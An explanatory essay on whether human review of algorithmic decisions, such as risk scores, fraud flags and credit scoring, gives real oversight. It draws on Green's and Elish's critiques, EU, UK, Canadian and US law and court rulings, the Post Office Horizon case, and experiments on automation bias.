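Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court was concerned that the scores might be wrong or biased, and required a list of these concerns to accompany them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. The score has no purpose if judges may use it only to support sentences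 they would have chosen anyway. To improve sentencing, it must change some sentences, which is what worried the court. A defender of the ruling could reply that a score can be one factor among many, but Green cites evidence that scores lead people to give more weight to risk without noticing.

Promising human review also lets an agency promote an algorithm's strengths and then play down its role when criticized. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise. When the public objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

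Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that made the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

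*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people in the position of those officers. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Work on a clogged pipe led to an automatic shutdown, after which a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but the designers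 had not given them the information they needed, and the managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the same pipe.

An official who sees only a score and a summary of the file is in a similar position to the operators in the accidents Elish describes. If she approves a wrong output, the record will show her decision, but probably not that the agency decided what she saw. Elish chose these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often this happens in public offices.

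*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. The paper cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to do worse than the better one where the AI outperformed the people, and better where it didn't. This undermines the assumption that adding a person to a good model improves it, but it doesn't mean that people decide worse with AI than without it.

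Green's argument would weaken if reviewers became good at catching errors. He leaves open how much they could improve and mentions promising designs, such as asking officials for a provisional decision before they see the model output. He remains sceptical because agencies adopt models that outperform their staff and then ask the same staff to check the models. He also assumes that flawed tools are accepted because of the promise of human review. That is plausible in the Wisconsin case, where the court made discretion a condition. It is harder to establish for agencies, which might have adopted the tools anyway to save money.

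### Refusing to predict

If neither the model nor the reviewer is good enough, an agency can do without the prediction. Green argues that agencies should reject a tool that violates fundamental rights or suits the decision badly, even if a person checks its output. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object more broadly to using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions about them on the predictions, as courts do with risk scores. They argue that developers' claims about the accuracy, fairness and efficiency of these tools do not hold up. Several of their objections concern failures described earlier, such as bad proxy targets and predictions that do not show who would benefit from help. They think redesigning the tools won't easily fix these problems, and they want developers to have to show that a tool is not harmful.

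This argument does not cover programs that calculate an award or sort documents. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances is a borderline case, because it estimates whether a request is fraudulent rather than what the applicant will do later.

Removing the model may not remove the need to predict. A judge deciding on bail has to guess whether the defendant will come back to court, with or without a score, and nobody can test her guesses on past cases as they can test a model. To avoid predicting, an agency has to change the decision itself, for instance by helping everyone who qualifies, choosing by lot, or deciding by present need. These changes can have drawbacks, such as the in-person appointments that DWP once required for every advance.

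Supporters of prediction can also hope for better models, though these would resolve only part of the objection. Whether a defendant turns up in court may depend on later events, such as a child falling sick or a missed bus, that no record could contain when the judge makes her decision.

### Which reasons survive better models

The argument that a person will catch errors gets weaker as models improve. A reviewer who corrects 30% of a model's errors reduces the total only if she introduces fewer errors than she corrects. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, she must wrongly change fewer than about 3.3% of its correct outputs. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.3%. Similarly, a person may add more inconsistency or bias than she removes.

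But average accuracy can hide errors that a person could still find. A model may become more accurate overall and still make mistakes about people whose circumstances are missing from its data. A system that reads letters might pick up one from a refuge, but only if the claimant thought to send it, so someone may still have to ask her why she moved.

Other reasons for a human decision do not depend on error rates. Corrêa and colleagues call human involvement a normative and political choice, which societies may keep making even if machines become able to do the checking. Legal authority is the clearest example, because even a program that is always right has no power to refuse a benefit unless the law grants it. A legislature can grant or withhold that power regardless of the program's accuracy.

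A better model may also write more convincing reasons, which makes it harder to tell whether the referee in Nevada had any of her own. Fewer errors mean fewer victims, but each victim still needs someone who can pay compensation and who would face consequences for a wrong decision.

Not all of these reasons require a person to review every case. The head of an agency can answer for its choice of model and threshold, and Green and Elish would both rather see blame placed at that level than on the reviewer. An official could explain a decision when a claimant asks, if she can find out what led to it. Individual justice, however, requires someone to consider the particular person before deciding. It also conflicts most with Huq's case for consistency. An agency that uses it to justify human review has to give officials enough time to learn about each person, and accept that they will sometimes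 treat two people with identical records differently.

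## What laws and courts require of the human decision-maker

Lawmakers who want a person to make the final decision usually describe that person's role in a few words. Of the 41 policy documents Green collected, 20 restrict decisions a system makes on its own, 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and 7 call for human input that is "meaningful".

In an invented case that helps to compare these rules, a benefits agency's fraud model flags 200 claims a day and recommends stopping payment on each. One official has the legal authority to decide, and she approves all 200 recommendations without opening a file. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, as in the earlier example, about 165 of the 200 claimants are honest. If she did read every file, she would have two and a quarter minutes for each in a working day of seven and a half hours.

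### Three ways of asking for a person

A solely automated decision is one that a system makes with no real human involvement and that has legal or similarly serious effects. Kenya and Argentina, among others in Green's survey, forbid such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people affected certain protections. The most common protection is a right to ask a person to review the decision afterwards. On a literal reading, none of this applies to the official with 200 flags, because a person made the final click. Green objects that an agency can avoid these rules through any nominal human involvement, so the rules may even encourage rubber-stamping. They also don't cover most of the disputed tools, because judges and child-welfare workers already make the final decision.

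Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion concern American risk tools used in criminal justice and child protection. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, wrote that staff should override the computed risk where appropriate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania wrote that its supervisors "have full discretion" over which reports of child neglect to investigate. Such documents give officials discretion but do not require them to use it. The official with 200 flags complies with these documents too, because she could reject any of the flags.

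Policies that ask for meaningful input come closest to ruling out what she does. According to Green, they require the reviewer to have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, wrote that a decision does not escape the restrictions on automation "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it". But none of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, so although approving 200 files unread clearly falls short, readers can't tell whether opening 20 of them would be enough.

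### When a score is already the decision

Many of the laws in the first group follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need such a law, because claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent if they need the money.

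The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, had to decide how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. The case that led to its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that somebody will repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

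The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The third condition was met because the German court had found that banks refuse consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

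The court's main reason was that the applicant would otherwise be unable to get the score explained. If only the bank made the decision, the credit agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. This matters for claimants who never learn that a model flagged them.

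By this reasoning, a court could well find that the model decided the 200 cases when it flagged them. The agency would then be acting unlawfully unless a statute authorised automated decisions of this kind. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose for such a statute. The statute would have to give claimants at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision, and it would have to comply with the GDPR's other principles, such as accuracy. So the GDPR does not always require a person to decide, but an agency without such a statute cannot make its automated decisions lawful by having a person click to approve them.

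The ruling is hard to apply to an agency for two reasons. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, so the gap in protection that worried the judges is smaller where one agency both runs the model and takes the decision. The judges also put no number on "strongly". A lender may follow the score in almost all cases because nobody looks at the applications, or because its staff look carefully and agree. The rate of agreement is the same either way, so an agency with a good model would need other evidence that its officials exercise their own judgement.

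The official is part of all 200 decisions under Baum and Laux's causal test, because none takes effect without her click. They acknowledge that whether a score legally counts as a decision is a separate question. The CJEU's answer shows why, since her click has no influence on which claimants lose their payments.

### Uber's drivers

The dispute closest to the 200 flags concerns Uber's automated dismissal of drivers from Portugal and the United Kingdom. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, summarizes the case in *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber argued that it had a human in the loop. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument because it found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act. In October the drivers won €584,000 in penalty payments because Uber had not complied, with another €4,000 due for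 each further day of noncompliance.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It handled the case because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, and the French authority, CNIL, cooperated on the investigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) traces the case to a 2020 collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber had deactivated accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers gave drivers low ratings. The Dutch authority considered these to be automated individual decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". They affected drivers significantly, since drivers cannot earn from rides while their accounts are blocked.

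Uber disputes this. It told Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The company said it would appeal, so the decision may change.

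The 2023 ruling is a better guide to the case of the 200 flags than the fine, which does not settle it because the Dutch authority found no reviewer at all. Uber did have reviewers, but the judges still found their part symbolic. The National Law Review, an American legal publication, draws a similar lesson from the fine, advising businesses that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to count as meaningful intervention. It suggests asking whether a person with enough information and authority to depart from the recommendation really reviews each decision. At two and a quarter minutes a file, the official could fail that test even with full authority.

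### What the agency has to explain

A person subject to a solely automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The leading case on what this means began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was in fact good.

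According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe to such a customer the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise or intelligible explanation. According to the commentary, describing every step of the process would not be enough either.

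For a claimant whose benefit has stopped, a useful explanation might be that the model flagged her because she changed her address and her bank account in the same month, and would not have flagged her if she had changed only one. If she had moved to a refuge, she could then respond with a letter from it. A formula with 60 weights would not show her which facts she needed to explain.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law may not contain a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

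This right applies only to solely automated decisions, so an agency has a reason to insist that a person decided. Claimants could then be denied an explanation of the model, while the official with 200 flags has no reasons of her own to give them. The SCHUFA ruling was meant to close this sort of gap, where an agency relies on an official's click to avoid its duty to explain.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes part of this gap. It gives a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision and the system's role in it when a person makes that decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. A claimant would not have to prove that the official had simply approved the model's output before asking how the model had influenced the official.

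### Duties to make oversight possible

The AI Act can classify a system as high-risk even when a person formally makes the final decision, as the National Law Review points out for employment tools. The classification depends largely on the system's purpose. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, so it would probably cover a model that leads an agency to stop payments.

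Article 14 mainly governs the design of a high-risk system. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops it or has it developed, must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, these overseers must be able to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
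- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A benefits agency would have to follow the provider's instructions, including those on human oversight, and assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system and suspend its use if it had reason to think the system endangered people's rights.

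Baum and Laux argue that the role of this oversight is to correct, whereas many readers take Article 22 of the GDPR to require a person to take part in the decision. An overseer who watches closely and rightly leaves every output alone may still be doing her job, because she would have stopped a bad one. A low number of overrides therefore does not prove a breach.

Responsibility for the 200 flags depends largely on why the official does not read them. If the agency set a target that leaves her two minutes a file, it has hardly supported her, and a regulator could hold it responsible under Article 26. If she had enough time and training but didn't look, responsibility is less clear, because neither article explicitly requires an overseer to open each file, though the provider's instructions may. This approach has the advantage of putting the duty on the organisations that design the screen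 and set the workload, rather than on the official at the end of the chain.

The Act is stricter for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Two officials who each approved 200 face matches without checking them would not meet this rule. The rule does not apply to fraud flags, and lawmakers can lift it where they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, which are among the areas where a false match does most harm.

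These duties do not yet bind an agency using a benefits model. Lawmakers postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the main European constraint on the official's 200 approvals.

### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Three governments outside the EU have chosen different triggers for their rules and different moments for a person to step in.

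| | Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | United States: memorandum M-25-21 | United Kingdom: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Federal departments | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Public bodies and companies |
| What brings a system under the rules | It assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision | Its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | It takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
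| What a person must do | Make the final decision, if the likely impact is high or very high | Oversee the system in a way that suits its risks, after training | Step in when the affected person asks |
| What the affected person can do | Use the department's channels to challenge the decision | Ask for human review and appeal, where appropriate | Make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |

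Canada's directive dates from 2019. A department must assess the likely impact of a system before using it and place it on one of four levels. At the lower two, where effects are moderate at most and likely to be reversible, the system may decide without a person. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision. The 2021 text, which Green quotes, also requires people to intervene at specific points in the process. The government has since revised the directive but kept the division between the lower and upper levels.

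Stopping someone's income would be hard to treat as minor, so the official's 200 flags would probably fall under one of the directive's upper levels. She does formally make the final decision, and a rule that requires this specifies little about how she must make it. But the directive also requires a department to explain to a person why it denied her a benefit. This would make the practice harder to defend, because an official who has not read the file can only repeat the model's output. However, the directive is an internal government policy and does not give a claimant a right to damages when a department ignores it.

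The American memorandum, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, replaced stricter guidance from the year before. It calls a system "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, even if a person makes the final decision. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor its results, train its operators, and ensure suitable human oversight, which approving the output unread would not provide. The agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless a senior official waives the requirement. As with Canada's directive, the claimant cannot sue the agency for breaking the memorandum itself, though she may have other grounds under benefits law or the Constitution.

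The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU, but the 2025 act replaced it with new provisions that came into force in February 2026. These put into law the regulators' idea that a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

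This definition clearly covers the official with 200 unread flags. But the act also relaxes the rules, so organisations may now take solely automated decisions for most purposes, as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. British social security law already allowed a computer to take benefit decisions if an official was responsible for its operation. So the agency could remove the official from the process and stay within data protection law, provided it gave claimants these safeguards. It would break the law if it kept her, treated her approvals as human decisions and gave claimants no safeguards.

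A supporter of the act can argue that this is more honest, because a right to contest a decision that everyone knows to be automated may be more useful than the signature of an official who takes no real responsibility for it. Green's objection still applies. Review after the event puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask for it, and correcting mistakes can be slow. About 165 honest claimants a day would have to notice the mistake and complain after their payments had stopped.

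British courts may take the CJEU's reading in SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because the judgment came after the UK had left the EU.

### What a judge may do with a score

American law on this question comes largely from criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case that Green criticises as circular, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that marked him as a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

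Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process. He objected that he could not check its accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that it described groups and not him, and that it took account of his sex. The state Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. On secrecy, it reasoned that he could see his questionnaire answers and the public records that went into the score, and correct any errors. That lets a defendant find errors in the inputs but not in how the score weights them. The CJEU later gave stronger rights to a customer who was refused a €10 phone contract. She can learn how the company used her data, and a court can examine what the company calls secret.

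The justices did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to send somebody to prison or for how long, and required them to give reasons for the sentence that stand independently of the score. The written warning that accompanies the scores must mention, among other things, that they rest on group data and that some studies suggest they overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), another case in Green's survey, the Indiana Supreme Court had been less strict, leaving trial judges to give such scores appropriate weight.

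A Wisconsin judge who treated defendants as the official treats her 200 claimants would break these rules, because she would have no independent reasons to give. But a judge who sees a high score, and then finds reasons in the file that fit it, would formally comply with them. An appeals court cannot tell from her written reasons what she would have decided without the score.

### Presuming that the computer worked

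Sometimes a computer's output is evidence in a trial. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is some evidence that it was not. The prosecution does not have to prove in advance that the system was reliable, but if the defence raises a real doubt, the prosecution must answer it.

Under a stricter 1984 statute, computer evidence was inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule in 1997 because it was hard to satisfy and did little good. It thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, leaving the general presumption in its place.

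The Post Office's Horizon system showed that this assumption about errors could be wrong. Horizon kept the accounts of post office branches, and when it showed money missing, the Post Office held the local sub-postmasters responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing when it was not, and had done so. These errors were not obvious and did not come from wrong entries by the sub-postmasters. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute.

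A sub-postmaster could in principle have rebutted the presumption, but the evidence of faults was in records held by the Post Office and by Fujitsu, the company that ran the system, and the Post Office failed to disclose it. Without that evidence, a defendant who knew only that her till didn't balance could not easily identify which program was at fault.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption and which kinds of computer evidence a new rule should cover. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone, bank and camera system worked, they would face the burden that led the Law Commission to recommend abolishing the 1984 rule, and defendants could dispute evidence that nobody really doubts. A narrower rule could apply to systems that calculate or infer something, such as Horizon, and leave out those that only store a message.

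If the agency prosecuted one of the 200 claimants for fraud, it might rely on a calculated overpayment, and the court would presume the calculation was right unless she could raise a doubt about it. The case file would also contain the official's approval, which a jury could easily mistake for an independent check of the calculation. To challenge the approval, the defence would have to find out that the official had approved 199 other claims that day without reading them.

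## Experiments on whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations

An official with the time, training and authority the law requires can still miss a mistake. Agencies find it hard to measure how often this happens because they seldom know which of a model's outputs were wrong. Experimenters usually know, since they choose the cases and often plant the errors themselves, so they can count how often people follow bad advice.

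People can also err by rejecting good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion when the advice comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. A reviewer who rejected everything would never accept a wrong output, so an experiment that counts only accepted bad advice can make stubbornness look like good judgment.

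### Hiring and lending with a biased system

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals from human resources departments and banks in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The centre first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and could pay back as much or as little as they liked. The researchers therefore knew how hard each applicant had worked and how much each had repaid.

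They then trained two kinds of system to predict these results. The "fair" one used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" one also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had actually performed. The systems gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, so users of the generic system could see plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". The researchers had also warned them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

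The professionals mostly disregarded both systems. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. They did not follow the fair system more often than the discriminatory one. The Commission has published two summaries of these results. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both are accurate, but the second, read alone, could suggest that professionals usually followed the biased system.

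Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that with the generic system, choices turned against women and Italians. The results chapter of the full report describes a milder effect on women, in which the generic system countered the existing preference for them and male professionals turned against them. In both accounts, the generic system pushed choices towards men and Germans.

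The researchers had asked the professionals beforehand what sort of applicant they favoured. These preferences affected their choices just as much with a system, even the fair one, as without one. An agency whose model passes a group fairness audit could therefore still make unfair decisions.

In this experiment, a "wrong" recommendation was an unfair one, not necessarily a mistaken one. On average, the generic system predicted performance better.

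| | No system | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid per 100 lent, with the professionals' own choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if they had followed the system | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the person hired, with the professionals' own choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if they had followed the system | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals who worked alone did no better than chance. Anyone who resisted the generic system gave up money, and a person who followed it may have understood that it was biased. The experiment therefore shows that even after a warning, professionals did not resist a discriminatory system more than a fair one, but not that they failed to notice the discrimination. The table probably also overstates how well the systems perform, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants and did not set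 any aside for a final test.

Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals how far they had relied on the system, and their answers were not significantly related to how far they had actually followed it. Users of the fair system did not rate it as fairer than users of the generic system rated theirs, although the researchers had told both groups what they were using. So an agency probably can't rely on reviewers' own accounts to find out whether they check the model.

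In later interviews, 13 of the participants said their role was to represent their employer, and they generally put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Employers could offer both, though the experiment did not test whether either would help.

### Advice that fits what people already think

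In a 2023 article, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe three Dutch experiments that come closer to public administration. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the third were civil servants. Participants received a prediction that other evidence gave them reason to doubt. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

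Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias. But their test measures whether people trust a machine more than a person. Someone who accepts a doubtful prediction from either source shows no automation bias on this test but still makes the mistake. For an agency that wants to know how many errors will get through, the number of people who accept the bad prediction matters more than the comparison with a human expert.

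Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not among the civil servants in the third. The third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm produced discriminatory results, and they suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. If they are right, alertness can improve within an organisation, though it may also fade once people stop talking about the scandal.

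Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments in which members of the public judged defendants awaiting trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they found that participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Participants also could not reliably tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Using the score led them to make higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

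A later experiment by Green and Chen, with 2,140 people, separated a score's effect on predictions from its effect on decisions. Seeing a score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the bail setting, this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. When participants awarded government loans, it made them more cautious and cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. A reviewer who looked only for errors in the score would miss this unintended shift, because it happens in her own judgment and can occur even when the score is correct.

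### Worse than the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, the AI system, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, as most laws on the subject require.

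To combine such different experiments, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. This puts experiments on hotel reviews and medical images on the same scale. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, a small effect).

One of the experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the system's advice 69%. People with the advice therefore made 14 fewer errors per hundred reviews than people without it, but 4 more than the system alone. They must have changed more of the system's right answers than its wrong ones. For example, if they corrected 9 of its 27 errors per hundred reviews, they must also have changed 13 of its right answers to end up with 31 errors.

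The same experimenters also tested people on bird photographs, where the AI system was again right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people using the system were right 90% of the time. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the system (g = 0.46), but worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. They did not test this explanation, but it would explain the hotel review results, where people did barely better than chance and so had no sound basis for deciding which of the system's answers to reject.

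The relevant comparison depends on the choice an agency faces. If the law forbids it to automate a decision, the large gain over unaided staff is a good argument for giving them the model. If it can choose between full automation and human review, the loss compared with the better of staff alone and the model alone is a reason to doubt human review. Even then, the agency has to know whether its staff or its model is better. The experimenters could tell because they had the right answers, but an agency that has never tested both on the same cases cannot.

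Results also varied widely around these averages. They were negative on average for tasks in which people chose between set options, and slightly positive for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, though there were too few of the latter to be conclusive. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts of a task to the AI system and others to the person. They showed a gain similar in size to that for the creative tasks, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance. The experiments also predate the latest models. Judging by the pattern in these results, human review would lower accuracy where a newer system now outperforms the people who check it.

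### Training and familiar work

Many of the people in these experiments had no training for the task, so a trained official might do better. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had to decide whether a plane belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

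In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as sex, age and accuracy in practice rounds.

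Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The number of trials used to calculate it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

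Training may explain the gap between cadets and the public, since West Point teaches its students about AI, but nobody assigned the training at random. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, about what guessing between two options would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when more people had used AI tools. The adjustments account for some of these differences, but not for the possibility that future officers care more about identifying enemy planes. An agency could get a clearer answer by training a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and sending both halves the same planted errors.

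*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) suggests that reviewers' familiarity with the work affects whether they notice wrong recommendations. The review found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who do many small tasks quickly for money, and asked them about things in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Others tested experts on work that was not theirs, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker, and all four studies that found none tested experts on such tasks.

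This is encouraging for caseworkers, but a count of studies does not show how large the bias was in each. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future from incomplete data, which is harder than checking something that has already happened. An official who judges whether a child will come to harm is an expert on a familiar task, but she is also making that kind of prediction. The experts' good results may therefore apply less well to her than to someone who checks payslips.

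The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows how easy it is to miss this difference in a study. About half of the professionals who took part worked in human resources, but even they probably had no experience of guessing which applicants would be quick at adding up numbers.

### Explanations, confidence and deciding first

Designers often try to help reviewers by showing them an explanation of the system's result or a confidence score. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with and without each aid and found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together. Explanations can still help in some cases and do harm in others, with the effects canceling out in the average. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, some studies found that people understood a model better and trusted it less blindly after reading explanations, while others found only that people had more to read.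 Explanations seemed to help more with predictions based on tables of data than with texts and images, which people could check for themselves.

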